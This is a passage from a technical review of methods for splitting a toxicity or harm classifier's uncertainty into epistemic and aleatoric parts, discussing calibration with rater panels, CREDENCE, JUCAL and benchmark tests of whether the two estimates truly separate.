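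Some quantities need far fewer votes. Panels of k votes determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. Since 2p(1 − p) contains no power higher than p², two votes per item are enough to estimate its average. Entropy is not a polynomial, so estimating it this way requires a polynomial approximation, and a close one needs many votes per item. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore recommend the quadratic measure for most purposes. Scaled to the same maximum as entropy, 1, it never differs from entropy by more than 0.15.

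### Calibrating an existing classifier

One way to apply the theory is to train a network on whole panels, as Johnson and colleagues did with pairs. Ahdritz and colleagues also propose a procedure that leaves the network unchanged:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, which needs only one label per text.
2. Sort a separate calibration set into bins by score, such as 0.45 to 0.55.
3. Collect k votes on each text in the calibration set and record the share who flagged it.
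4. When a new text falls into a bin, use the bin's recorded shares as its second-order distribution.

The tests used CIFAR-10H, with 100 bins, and FER+, which has ten labels for each of about 36,000 photographs of faces. Each label names an emotion, such as happy or sad. The table shows the average error in the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which is measured as entropy.

| Votes per image | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
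|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 3 | not tested | 0.217 |
| 4 | not tested | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.158 | not tested |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | not tested |

With two votes, the procedure only matched the error of an ensemble of eight networks, which was 0.308 on CIFAR-10H. With five votes, the procedure's error was about half that. The figure of 0.041 for FER+ is probably too favorable, because the distributions treated as true in that test were shares of only ten votes. A larger panel would have shown how much uncertainty ten votes miss.

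Training directly on panels did worse on FER+, with an error of 0.355 for four votes compared with 0.139 for the binning procedure. The bins may have differed between the two approaches, so the comparison is not exact. The binning procedure is also more practical for platforms, which can add it to a classifier already in use.

### Noise in small rater panels

The errors for two or three votes are large partly because small panels hide disagreement. If raters split evenly over a comment, all k members of a panel vote the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^k, and the recorded vote share then makes the comment look clear. The table also shows how much of the true average of 2p(1 − p) remains when recorded shares replace p.

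| Raters | Unanimous votes on an evenly contested comment | Aleatoric uncertainty captured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 67% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 90% |

A panel of k raters captures (k − 1)/k of the aleatoric uncertainty. The rest is missed because using the recorded share in the formula is equivalent to comparing each vote with every vote in the panel, including itself, and a vote always agrees with itself. The missing uncertainty is then counted as epistemic. For the contested group, panels of three would give an aleatoric part of 0.33 and an epistemic part of 0.17, although the true epistemic part is zero. Comparing only votes from different raters, or equivalently multiplying the aleatoric part by k/(k − 1), removes this bias.

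The correction works for group averages, but a single comment's panel remains noisy. Suppose half of the comments in a dataset are evenly contested and the other half are completely clear. Among comments with a unanimous panel of three, 20% are contested. With panels of five, this falls to about 6%.

Larger panels also cost more per comment. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to divide a budget between more votes per item and more items. The choice can make little difference to the group average. In the group where 60% of comments are evenly contested and the rest are clear, 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 0.02 for the disagreement rate, whether they form 500 pairs or 200 panels of five. A platform would learn more about individual comments from panels of five, but would cover more kinds of comment with pairs.

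### Later work and tests on text

In an artificial text task, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". They then measured how much the probability of a statement rose after the model had seen the same statement as a first answer. A large rise meant that the model did not know the digit. For the same number of remaining answers, rejecting statements with a large rise left fewer false ones than rejecting improbable statements. However, some confidence values were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Calibrating pairs of sentences is harder than calibrating the four vote combinations that a harm classifier would need.

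Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, applied the binning procedure to SNLI and ChaosNLI, two datasets in which several people judged how one sentence relates to another. They used the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide which items to send to a more accurate predictor. Once they had calibrated the original model, this worked little better than using total uncertainty, because total and aleatoric uncertainty rose and fell together across the bins. People disagreed considerably more on some items than on others, so Peale and colleagues suspect that the problem came from the training or from the bins, which depended only on the predicted class and its score.

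*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues at Spotify, 2026) describes a method for models that report both a score and a variance, such as ensembles. The method fits one smooth function that predicts a rater's vote from these two numbers, and another that predicts whether two raters will both vote "toxic". Subtracting the square of the first prediction from the second gives a corrected variance. Suppose an ensemble reports a score of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 for some comments. If the first prediction is also 0.5, but both raters flag 35% of such comments, the corrected variance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. Because the functions use the ensemble's variance as well as its score, comments with the same score can get different estimates if the ensemble disagrees more about some of them.

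Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the model's outputs, because without it the estimate of the calibration error might never improve as data accumulate. With the noise, the estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n pairs, and they prove that no method can do much better. This rate describes how precisely calibration error can be estimated, and a well-calibrated model can still have high epistemic uncertainty.

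The exact value of p is never known for real text. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by generating memos from simulated processes with known probabilities, for example about whether a company will default on its debts. They can then compare the same predictor with both the distribution of true probabilities and the distribution of label shares when each memo has only a few labels. These two distributions can differ greatly. For the contested group, a predictor that perfectly matched the shares from pairs of labels would put a quarter of its weight on 0 and a quarter on 1, although every true value is 0.5.

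### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee holds on average over texts that receive the same prediction. Suppose a bin contains comments with a score of about 0.05. Every rater would flag the 1% that are coded insults like comment A, and 4% of raters would flag each of the others. The total uncertainty is then 0.094, of which 0.076 is aleatoric and 0.018, or 19%, is epistemic. An ensemble whose members all gave these comments 0.05 would show no epistemic uncertainty. The votes can therefore reveal an error that all the models share, provided the calibration set includes the insult and raters recognize it. But all comments in the bin get the same estimate, so a moderator still cannot tell which ones contain the insult.

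The variation within such a group is called grouping loss. Ordinary calibration measures do not capture it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) develops estimators for it. The size of the loss depends on which differences between comments the classifier can detect. A classifier that gives every comment the average score can be perfectly calibrated, but all the differences between comments then count as epistemic uncertainty. A high estimate can therefore result from a model that is too simple as well as from a lack of data.

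The votes also have to be independent draws from the same rater pool. Suppose a comment divides the pool into two equal communities, one that always flags it and one that never does. Random pairs of raters disagree half the time. If both raters always come from the same community, they never disagree, and the comment looks unambiguous. If a platform picks one rater from each community to get a balanced panel, the two always disagree. The aleatoric estimate is then 1.0, twice the total uncertainty of 0.5, and the epistemic estimate is −0.5. A platform with balanced panels would have to reweight the pairs before using this formula.

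Finally, the calibration set has to resemble the comments the classifier will see. If the coded insult spreads from 1% to 10% of the comments in the bin, the true epistemic part rises from 0.018 to 0.166. The stored estimate stays at 0.018 until the platform collects votes on a new random sample.

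## Training a separate output to predict disagreement

A network that predicts pairs of votes derives both estimates from one set of outputs. Another design gives each estimate its own part of the network and its own training signal. The epistemic estimate is the spread of predictions from several prediction heads, which are small trainable layers on top of a shared language model. The aleatoric estimate comes from a separate output that learns to predict how much raters will disagree. The network needs raters' votes only during training.

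The entropy split computes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from the same predictions, so the two estimates often rise and fall together. With a separate output for disagreement, they can move independently. But they no longer add up to total uncertainty or share a unit, so a moderator can't tell which kind makes up most of a comment's uncertainty.

### From text to routing category

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind called CREDENCE. It estimates a few human-readable attributes of a text, called concepts, then computes the label from those concepts alone. For a restaurant review, the concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise.

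A frozen encoder, a pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed, turns the text into a list of numbers. Five heads take this list as input, and each estimates the probability of every attribute. The heads differ in adapter size, dropout rate and how they summarize the encoder's output, because identical heads would converge on the same estimates. Suppose they give 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78 for "insults someone". The probability interval then runs from 0.62 to 0.78, and the variance of the five values, 0.0032, is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

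A linear classifier then turns the average attribute probabilities into a label, and the intervals give bounds on its score. For example, the score for "hateful" might be twice the probability of an insult minus the probability that the writer is joking. If the insult interval ran from 0.62 to 0.78 and the joking interval from 0.1 to 0.3, the score would lie between 2 × 0.62 − 0.3 = 0.94 and 2 × 0.78 − 0.1 = 1.46.

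The disagreement output gives a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute. Its training target is 1 if the raters disagreed and 0 if they agreed. The estimate therefore depends on the number of raters. If 90% of people would flag a comment, three randomly chosen raters will disagree about it 27% of the time, while ten will disagree 65% of the time.

CREDENCE splits its epistemic and aleatoric estimates at their medians, which sorts texts into four categories. It automates the decision when both estimates are low, flags a need for more training data when only the epistemic estimate is high, sends the text to a human when only the aleatoric estimate is high, and abstains when both are high. Because the thresholds are medians, half of all texts count as high on each estimate, even if the model has learned everything it could.

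### Results on hate speech

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) allows a direct test on harm, using 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46, close to the figure for Wulczyn and colleagues' personal attack data. Mathew and colleagues excluded from their analysis the 919 posts on which all three raters chose different labels. In the remaining posts, disagreement is measured as coarsely as in the three-rater panels in Alies and colleagues' hate speech data.

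The table shows the rank correlation of the epistemic estimate with the classifier's errors, and of the aleatoric estimate with disagreement among raters.

| Method | Accuracy | Epistemic, with errors | Aleatoric, with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 73.8% | 0.178 | 0.234 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 0.195 | 0.267 |
| Evidential classifier | 72.9% | 0.134 | 0.198 |
| Ensemble of attribute-based models | 74.2% | 0.184 | 0.271 |
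| CREDENCE with RoBERTa | 74.8% | 0.267 | 0.445 |
| CREDENCE with DeBERTa | 76.3% | 0.289 | 0.463 |
| CREDENCE with RoBERTa, no disagreement output | 75.1% | 0.263 | 0.271 |

CREDENCE led on both measures. It also led among the versions with RoBERTa, which are the fairer comparison because DeBERTa is a stronger encoder. The correlations with errors look low partly because an error is a yes-or-no outcome, which caps them at about 0.74 here. CREDENCE's correlation of 0.289 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70 for detecting errors, and the deep ensemble's 0.195 to about 0.63.

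The last row shows why the model leads on disagreement. Without the disagreement output, Mukherjee and colleagues had to use the spread of the heads' predictions instead, and the correlation fell to that of an ordinary ensemble. The baselines had no such output either, so the comparison mostly tests whether learning from the split votes helps. The comparison lacks the most informative baseline, a single model trained on soft labels, which did far better than an ensemble in Alies and colleagues' tests on another hate speech dataset.

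Some of the 0.445 may also come from recognizing a post's category. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that raters disagreed on 67.9% of the offensive posts in HateXplain and 35.5% of the normal ones. With 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts, a score that only separated these two categories would have a correlation of about 0.32 with disagreement on those posts. That is higher than any baseline in the table, although it assumes perfect separation and ignores the hateful posts.

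Modeling disagreement also does not settle which label a contested post should get. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that 42.6% of all disagreement in the dataset is over whether a post is hateful or offensive. Its network with a separate output for each annotator was 28 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones, compared with a 22-point gap for ordinary training.

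Ensembles trained on majority labels did better on photographs of facial expressions. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), the aleatoric part of such an ensemble's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.657 with disagreement. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.671, for a model trained directly on the distribution of votes. But the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty also correlated with disagreement, at 0.586, so disagreement about a face could be mistaken for a gap in the model's knowledge.

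### What "unknown" means in restaurant reviews

CREDENCE's best result is a correlation of 0.785 on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews. Removing the disagreement output cut it to 0.356, while the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and errors only fell from 0.287 to 0.285. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn disagreement from people and can't recover it from the spread among heads.

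However, the 0.785 measures something different from disagreement. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked five raters whether a review was positive or negative about each attribute, or expressed no view, which they coded as "unknown". CREDENCE's target on this dataset is the share of raters who chose "unknown". If a review never mentions noise, all five should choose "unknown", which puts the target at its maximum even though nobody disagrees.

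The other results fit this reading. The correlation was highest for noise, which raters marked "unknown" 75.8% of the time, and lowest for food, which they marked "unknown" 25% of the time. Reviews with high aleatoric estimates averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the rest, and short reviews leave more out. One example consists only of the word "Disappointing.", which clearly judges the restaurant but doesn't mention the food or the service.

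Oddly, CREDENCE got the overall sentiment right for 85.7% of the reviews it marked confident and ambiguous, but for only 78.8% of those it marked confident and clear. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that many ambiguous reviews have a clear majority label despite some dissent. Omitted attributes would be a simpler explanation, because a review can be obviously negative even if it does not mention noise.

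Mukherjee and colleagues replaced some of the model's predicted attributes with the true labels. On CEBaB, this raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points when they chose the attributes with the highest aleatoric estimates, but by only 6.4 points when they chose those with the highest epistemic estimates. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset whose attribute labels came from a language model, the average gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points. This difference was the most surprising result, since epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the kind that more information can reduce.

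Their explanation is that raters tend to disagree about the attributes that matter most for the final label, while the heads disagree about rare cases with little influence on it. The result may also follow from the definitions, because a correction gives the model the outcome of a vote, which for a contested text would remain uncertain even after perfect training. Telling a moderator that a panel found comment B, the sarcastic jab, insulting would settle that comment but leave the next jab just as uncertain. By contrast, labelling more examples of a coded insult would improve every later score for it, a benefit that the experiment did not measure.

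The evidence is also limited, with two runs on SST-2 and one on CEBaB. SST-2 has no record of disagreement for the aleatoric output to learn. The paper describes correcting the top five attributes, but CEBaB has only four. Correcting all four would have given the same gain under either ranking, so the procedure must have differed from the one described.

### Keeping the training signals apart

CREDENCE's two estimates come from different parameters, and Mukherjee and colleagues argue that they therefore can't collapse into a single score. They did not report the correlation between the estimates. A follow-up by Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, measures that correlation and replaces the spread among heads with a dedicated epistemic output.

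The frozen encoder represents each text with 768 numbers, and two projections of 384 dimensions each extract features for the uncertainty outputs. A term in the loss pushes the projections to be orthogonal, so that they do not overlap. The aleatoric output learns to predict the entropy of the raters' votes. For example, if three of five raters choose "positive" and two choose "unknown", its target is 0.67 nats. The epistemic output learns to predict how far the predicted probability of an attribute is from its label.

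The central theorem concerns gradients, which determine how each parameter changes during training. The epistemic loss doesn't contain the aleatoric parameters, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. Likewise, the aleatoric loss has zero gradient with respect to the epistemic parameters. A stop-gradient treats the prediction as a fixed number in the epistemic loss, so the network can't reduce that loss by altering its predictions. In 24 training runs, every gradient between the two outputs was exactly zero. This confirms that the code works as designed, but the design would make these gradients zero whatever the outputs had learned.

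Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that isolated outputs can still be correlated, since both depend on the same encoded text. Their main experiments therefore add a penalty on the squared correlation between the two outputs. This penalty depends on both sets of parameters, so it reconnects the gradients that the theorem separates. The table compares those experiments with runs without the penalty.

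| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy | Between the two estimates | Epistemic, with errors | Aleatoric, with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Yes | 72.4% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| HateXplain | No | 57.5% | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| CEBaB | Yes | 82.3% | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| CEBaB | No | 58.6% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| GoEmotions | Yes | 55.8% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| GoEmotions | No | 40.4% | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

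In the main experiments, the two uncertainty estimates from ensembles and dropout had correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 on these datasets. The new design kept the correlation much lower with or without the penalty, but the estimates were much less informative without it. The epistemic output hardly predicted errors on CEBaB, and the aleatoric output did worse on HateXplain than an ordinary ensemble, which reached 0.34. Accuracy also fell by about 15 to 24 points without the penalty. Removing the penalty should not affect accuracy, because the uncertainty outputs share no trainable parameters with the classifier. Other settings probably differed too, so the size of the penalty's effect is unclear.

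Low correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates is a weak test of whether they measure different kinds of uncertainty, since random numbers are uncorrelated with everything. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out the training on raters' votes, the two estimates for CEBaB stayed nearly uncorrelated, but the aleatoric estimate's correlation with disagreement fell from 0.74 to 0.25.

The remaining two benchmarks, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain questions with several valid answers. Their measure of ambiguity is based on how often each answer appears alongside the question's keywords in Wikipedia. On MAQA*, the main version's epistemic and aleatoric estimates had a correlation of 0.07, and its aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.45 with ambiguity. Without the penalty and the orthogonal projections, the correlation between the two estimates rose to 0.85, but the aleatoric estimate's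 correlation with ambiguity also doubled, to 0.91. The pattern was weaker on AmbigQA*, where the correlation with ambiguity rose from 0.42 to 0.58.

Training should not push the correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates to zero. If heated arguments are rare in the training data and raters also disagree about them, good estimates of both uncertainties should be high for them, and a penalty on the correlation would distort at least one.

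The epistemic output has a further problem, because its target includes disagreement. Suppose half of raters would call comment B insulting and the model correctly predicts 0.5. Each label is 1 or 0, so the gap is always 0.5, and the epistemic output learns a high value even though the model has nothing left to learn about B. If a share p of raters would choose an attribute and the model predicts p exactly, the average gap from a single rater's label is 2p(1 − p). This is the rate at which two raters disagree, which the previous section used to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The paper's argument that the outputs become uncorrelated assumes that the target excludes this part of the error, but the loss doesn't subtract it. The penalty may remove some of it by pushing the epistemic output away from what the aleatoric output has learned.

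A good epistemic estimate should also fall as training data accumulate. Mukherjee and colleagues increased the training data from 25% to 100% of CEBaB and found that the average gradient of the epistemic loss shrank from 0.687 to 0.646, which they interpret as a sign of reducible uncertainty. But a gradient measures how strongly training is still changing the parameters, and it can shrink without any change in the uncertainty reported for a text.

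### Rescaling both parts after training

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, instead keep the usual ensemble and entropy split, and correct the sizes of the epistemic and aleatoric parts afterwards. They observe that the spread of an ensemble depends on settings such as the learning rate, which engineers usually choose for other reasons. An ensemble can therefore exaggerate one kind of uncertainty while understating the other.

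Where temperature scaling fits one constant, JUCAL fits two. For two classes, let f_m be the log-odds that model m gives a comment, and f̄ their average. The corrected log-odds are

[f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)] / c₁

Raising c₁ moves every model's prediction towards 0.5, which mainly increases the aleatoric part. Raising c₂ moves the models' predictions further apart, which mainly increases the epistemic part. JUCAL tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair that gives the averaged prediction the lowest cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled texts.

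Suppose three models give one comment probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12, and all three give another comment 0.08. The averages are 0.063 and 0.08. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the first average rises to 0.177, while the second stays at 0.08 because its probabilities have no spread to enlarge. The comment that the models disagree about now ranks higher. Temperature scaling of the averages could not have changed their order.

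Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks with fine-tuned language models of 17 to 770 million parameters. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, JUCAL lowered test cross-entropy by up to 15%. It also reduced the number of labels needed to include the right one with high confidence, typically 99%, by up to 20%. On most datasets and measures, an ensemble of five models calibrated with JUCAL did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of fifty, which takes ten times as much computation to run.

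They also compared models trained on 10% of each dataset with models trained on all of it. With ensembles of fifty, the epistemic part fell substantially on all six tasks as the data grew, but the aleatoric part showed no consistent decline. This is more direct evidence than a shrinking gradient because it comes from the estimates themselves.

For a harm classifier, JUCAL's main limitation is that it fits the averaged prediction to one label per text. It can learn that disagreement among models tends to accompany errors, but those labels don't show whether raters disagreed. Its two constants are also the same for every text, and they can't change the epistemic and aleatoric parts independently. Heiss and colleagues point out that when the average prediction is 0.5, total entropy is at its maximum, so increasing one part reduces the other. If every model gives comment A, the coded insult,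 a probability of 0.05, multiplying their differences by any c₂ still gives zero.

### Disagreement predictions on thin data

An output trained on votes is also a prediction, so it needs relevant examples as much as the toxicity score does, even if it seems to avoid this dependence on the models' spread. No training comment contains the coded insult, so the disagreement output has no votes about it to learn from. If the encoder represents the insult like an innocent phrase, the output will predict that raters agree. The five heads will probably agree too, so CREDENCE would treat A as safe to automate. If the encoder instead places the insult near slang that raters disagree about, A would look contested, and a moderator might debate policy when the platform needed labels from people who know the term.

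All informed raters would flag A, so a low disagreement estimate for it would happen to be correct. But the output would be just as low for an equally unfamiliar phrase that splits informed raters evenly. Similarly, the learned aleatoric estimate in Kendall and Gal's image tests did not increase on scenes unlike the training data.

A few examples may not be enough either. If two training comments contain a new phrase that divides people evenly, and two raters judge each comment, there is a 25% chance that both pairs agree. The output would then learn to predict little disagreement about the phrase.

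The definition of harm can change as well as the vocabulary. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) notes that definitions of hate speech differ between research projects, laws and platform policies, so raters fall back on their own understanding. Yadav estimated disagreement from the spread among a comment's scores on several attributes, and tested this signal on another platform with labels for hate speech instead of toxicity. The classifier still had an AUROC of 0.81, but the disagreement signal's AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A disagreement output trained on one platform's votes could fail in the same way while the main score still looked reliable.

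One remedy is to train several disagreement outputs and measure their spread, which would show how uncertain the model's predictions about raters are. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) already uses the necessary parts. It trains one ensemble on the true labels to estimate epistemic uncertainty, then fine-tunes copies of its members on soft labels from experts to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. If those copies predicted disagreement rates of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 for the same comment, a moderator would know not to trust their average. Harm datasets have no true label apart from the raters' votes, so the first ensemble would have to learn from majority labels, but the second could work as it does in medicine. The second ensemble would still miss comment A if its members shared a flawed encoder.

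## Tests of whether the two estimates separate

A method can produce separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates even if both measure the same thing. Researchers check for this by correlating the two estimates, comparing each with an outside signal such as disagreement among raters, or changing one cause of uncertainty to see which estimate changes. Most of the evidence comes from photographs and factual questions, so it bears on harm classifiers only indirectly. The HateXplain results in the previous section do concern harm, but they include only the first two kinds of test.

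### Correlating the estimates

If two estimates rank every text in the same order, one of them is redundant. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that the two estimates rank images in nearly the same order. They reimplemented 19 methods, including ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations and evidential classifiers, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy split applies to them. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them.

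Some of this correlation comes from the data. Images that people disagree about are relatively rare in ImageNet, so models' epistemic uncertainty about them is also higher. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the models' epistemic estimates with the entropy of human raters' votes instead of the aleatoric estimates. This correlation was at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest of the original correlation to the formulas.

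The comparison probably understates the overlap in the data. A limited number of votes gives a noisy measure of disagreement, and noise lowers correlations. If measured disagreement had a correlation of 0.7 with true disagreement, and the measurement errors were random, a real correlation of 0.64 would appear as 0.45. Even 0.64 is well below 0.78 and 0.99.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) object to the test itself in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They argue that if the two true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, good estimates of them have to be correlated too. Such a correlation is plausible in harm data. Suppose that 10% of comments are contested, and that 60% of the contested comments, but only 10% of the others, belong to kinds that are rare in the training data. Perfect indicators of contested comments and of rare ones would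 then have a correlation of 0.42. The objection explains a moderate correlation between the estimates well, but it would explain one of 0.99 only if the contested comments and the rare ones were almost the same comments.

On HateXplain, the two estimates had correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 in Mukherjee and colleagues' ensembles and dropout networks. Correlations that high are suspicious, but calling them a failure to separate the estimates would require knowing how often the contested posts in HateXplain are also unusual.

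### Comparing each estimate with an outside signal

Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, test whether each estimate varies with its own signal and not with the other one. The aleatoric estimate should be high where raters disagree, and it should not distinguish familiar inputs from out-of-distribution ones. The epistemic estimate should do the reverse. Kahl and colleagues work on image segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to an object, and they found that researchers in their field rarely checked claims about which kind of uncertainty an estimate captures. For example, two highly cited studies assumed without testing that averaging predictions over altered copies of an image captures aleatoric uncertainty, and a later study assumed, also without testing, that it captures epistemic uncertainty.

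Kahl and colleagues generated three-dimensional images of spheres and cubes. To create aleatoric uncertainty, they blurred the edges of the spheres and simulated three raters who drew those edges differently. To create epistemic uncertainty, they changed color, shape and position. They also tested real images, including street scenes and lung scans that four raters had each marked. The two kinds of uncertainty could be separated on the simulated images, but not necessarily on the real ones. One likely reason is that whoever builds a simulation can keep ambiguous objects from also being unfamiliar, which nobody can do with real scans or comments.

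Mucsányi and colleagues found that each estimate did well at the task meant for the other. On ImageNet, the aleatoric part of the entropy split was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. The epistemic part was notably good at predicting disagreement among raters.

Combining two unrelated methods separated the estimates much more cleanly. The aleatoric estimate came from the predictions of a single ordinary network. The epistemic estimate was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes, adjusted for how spread out the classes are. The correlation between the two was only 0.15. The distance was unrelated to disagreement among raters and detected corrupted images better than any other method. But the comparison was unfair, because only the distance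 was tuned on examples of the same corruptions at the same strength, and it lost its lead when the corruptions were one step stronger. A platform could not tune the distance this way for comment A, the coded insult, because it has no examples of slang it has not yet encountered.

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* applied both checks to its facial-expression ensemble. The table shows the previous section's correlations with disagreement alongside the results for corrupted images.

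| Estimate | Correlation with disagreement | AUROC for corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Epistemic | 0.586 | 0.599 |

Each estimate did only slightly better than the other on its own task, and both rose when images were corrupted. The paper calls this "conditional separation" and argues that it is enough to be useful. The epistemic estimate gave stronger results on pictures that contained no face, with an AUROC of 0.754.

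The paper's practical test is less encouraging. It used a threshold on the epistemic estimate that rejected 70% of the corrupted images, and measured how many ambiguous but uncorrupted faces were kept. The threshold kept 18% of them, compared with 9.8% for a threshold on a single model's confidence. The paper presents this as a 1.8-fold improvement, but both scores did worse than chance, since rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. They did worse because they tended to be higher for ambiguous faces than for corrupted ones.

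Corrupted images are also an imperfect signal of epistemic uncertainty. A blurred face is harder for people to read, so true aleatoric uncertainty may rise along with epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues used only mild corruptions when comparing estimates with human votes, because the votes might not hold for stronger ones. A test on harm data could avoid this problem by using unfamiliar comments on which informed raters agree, such as Comment A.

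### Changing one cause at a time

A controlled experiment doesn't depend on how the two kinds of uncertainty happen to overlap in a dataset. For a toxicity classifier, it could use Wulczyn and colleagues' personal attack data. The experimenter would train one ensemble on 10,000 comments and another on 100,000, then train two more on the same comments after replacing 40% of the votes with coin flips. The test comments, the share of attacks and the type of network would stay the same. Networks with the smaller training sets would need more passes through the data so that they don't stop learning too early.

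The classifiers should learn from soft labels, because majority labels would hide most of the noise. If 5% of raters would flag a comment, the coin flips raise the expected share of "toxic" votes to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23. But with ten votes per comment, a "toxic" majority would occur only 1.3% of the time.

The table shows what the entropy split should give for that comment if it works perfectly. The values are for an ideal learner that has the equivalent of 100 votes on the comment after training on the small set and 1,000 after training on the large one.

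| Training set | Votes | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Original | 0.194 | 0.0048 |
| Small | 40% coin flips | 0.534 | 0.0050 |
| Large | Original | 0.198 | 0.0005 |
| Large | 40% coin flips | 0.539 | 0.0005 |

Training on ten times as much data cuts the epistemic part to a tenth, and adding noise nearly triples the aleatoric part. Each change barely affects the other part. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates the same expected effect of training-set size.

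Several results would count against the split. If the aleatoric part changed substantially with the size of the training set, it would partly reflect a lack of data. If the epistemic part rose with the noise, it would partly reflect disagreement. If the epistemic part did not fall as the data grew, it would not measure a lack of data. Shen and colleagues found that it did not fall in evidential classifiers. If both parts always moved together, they would be two versions of total uncertainty.

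The predicted effect of noise depends on the formula. In the variance split, the same ideal learner's epistemic part rises from 0.0005 to 0.0018 when coin flips replace 40% of the votes in the small training set, because a fixed number of votes gives a less precise estimate of a share near 0.23 than of one near 0.05. Mutual information roughly cancels this effect because it divides the variance by a term that grows at the same rate.

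### What happened when researchers tried it

De Jong and colleagues ran the two halves of this experiment separately, training on between 1% and 100% of the data in one and shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels in the other. They tested four ways of producing varied predictions, including dropout and ensembles of ten models, on two image datasets, a table of chemical measurements of wines, and brain recordings.

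The epistemic part of the entropy split fell as the amount of data grew, as it should, and stayed fairly stable as noise increased. The aleatoric part rose with noise, but it usually rose with the amount of data too, when it should have stayed level. Networks trained on very little data can become overconfident, which might explain why their aleatoric estimates started too low. An alternative in which each network also outputs a variance for its own scores did worse, because both of its parts rose with noise.

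De Jong and colleagues combine these results into a single error score, which is 0 for a perfect split. Ideally, each estimate would have a correlation of 1 with its own cause and 0 with the other cause, and the score is the average distance from those values. The drop in accuracy stands in for the true amount of uncertainty. Averaged over the datasets, the entropy split scored between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on the method, and the alternative scored between 0.51 and 0.73.

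De Jong and colleagues point out that total uncertainty responds to both causes, so it would pass any test that only checks whether each estimate tracks its own cause. A method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates, and tracked both causes perfectly, would have an error score of (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Against that baseline, the entropy split was only a little better than no split, and the alternative was worse.

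An ensemble that de Jong and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet had the best error score, 0.25. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the loss of accuracy from missing data and 0.015 with the loss from noise. Nearly all of the remaining error came from the aleatoric estimate, which responded to the amount of data almost as strongly as the epistemic estimate did. With an ensemble like this, a high epistemic estimate could be taken as a sign of thin data, but a high aleatoric estimate would still be hard to interpret.

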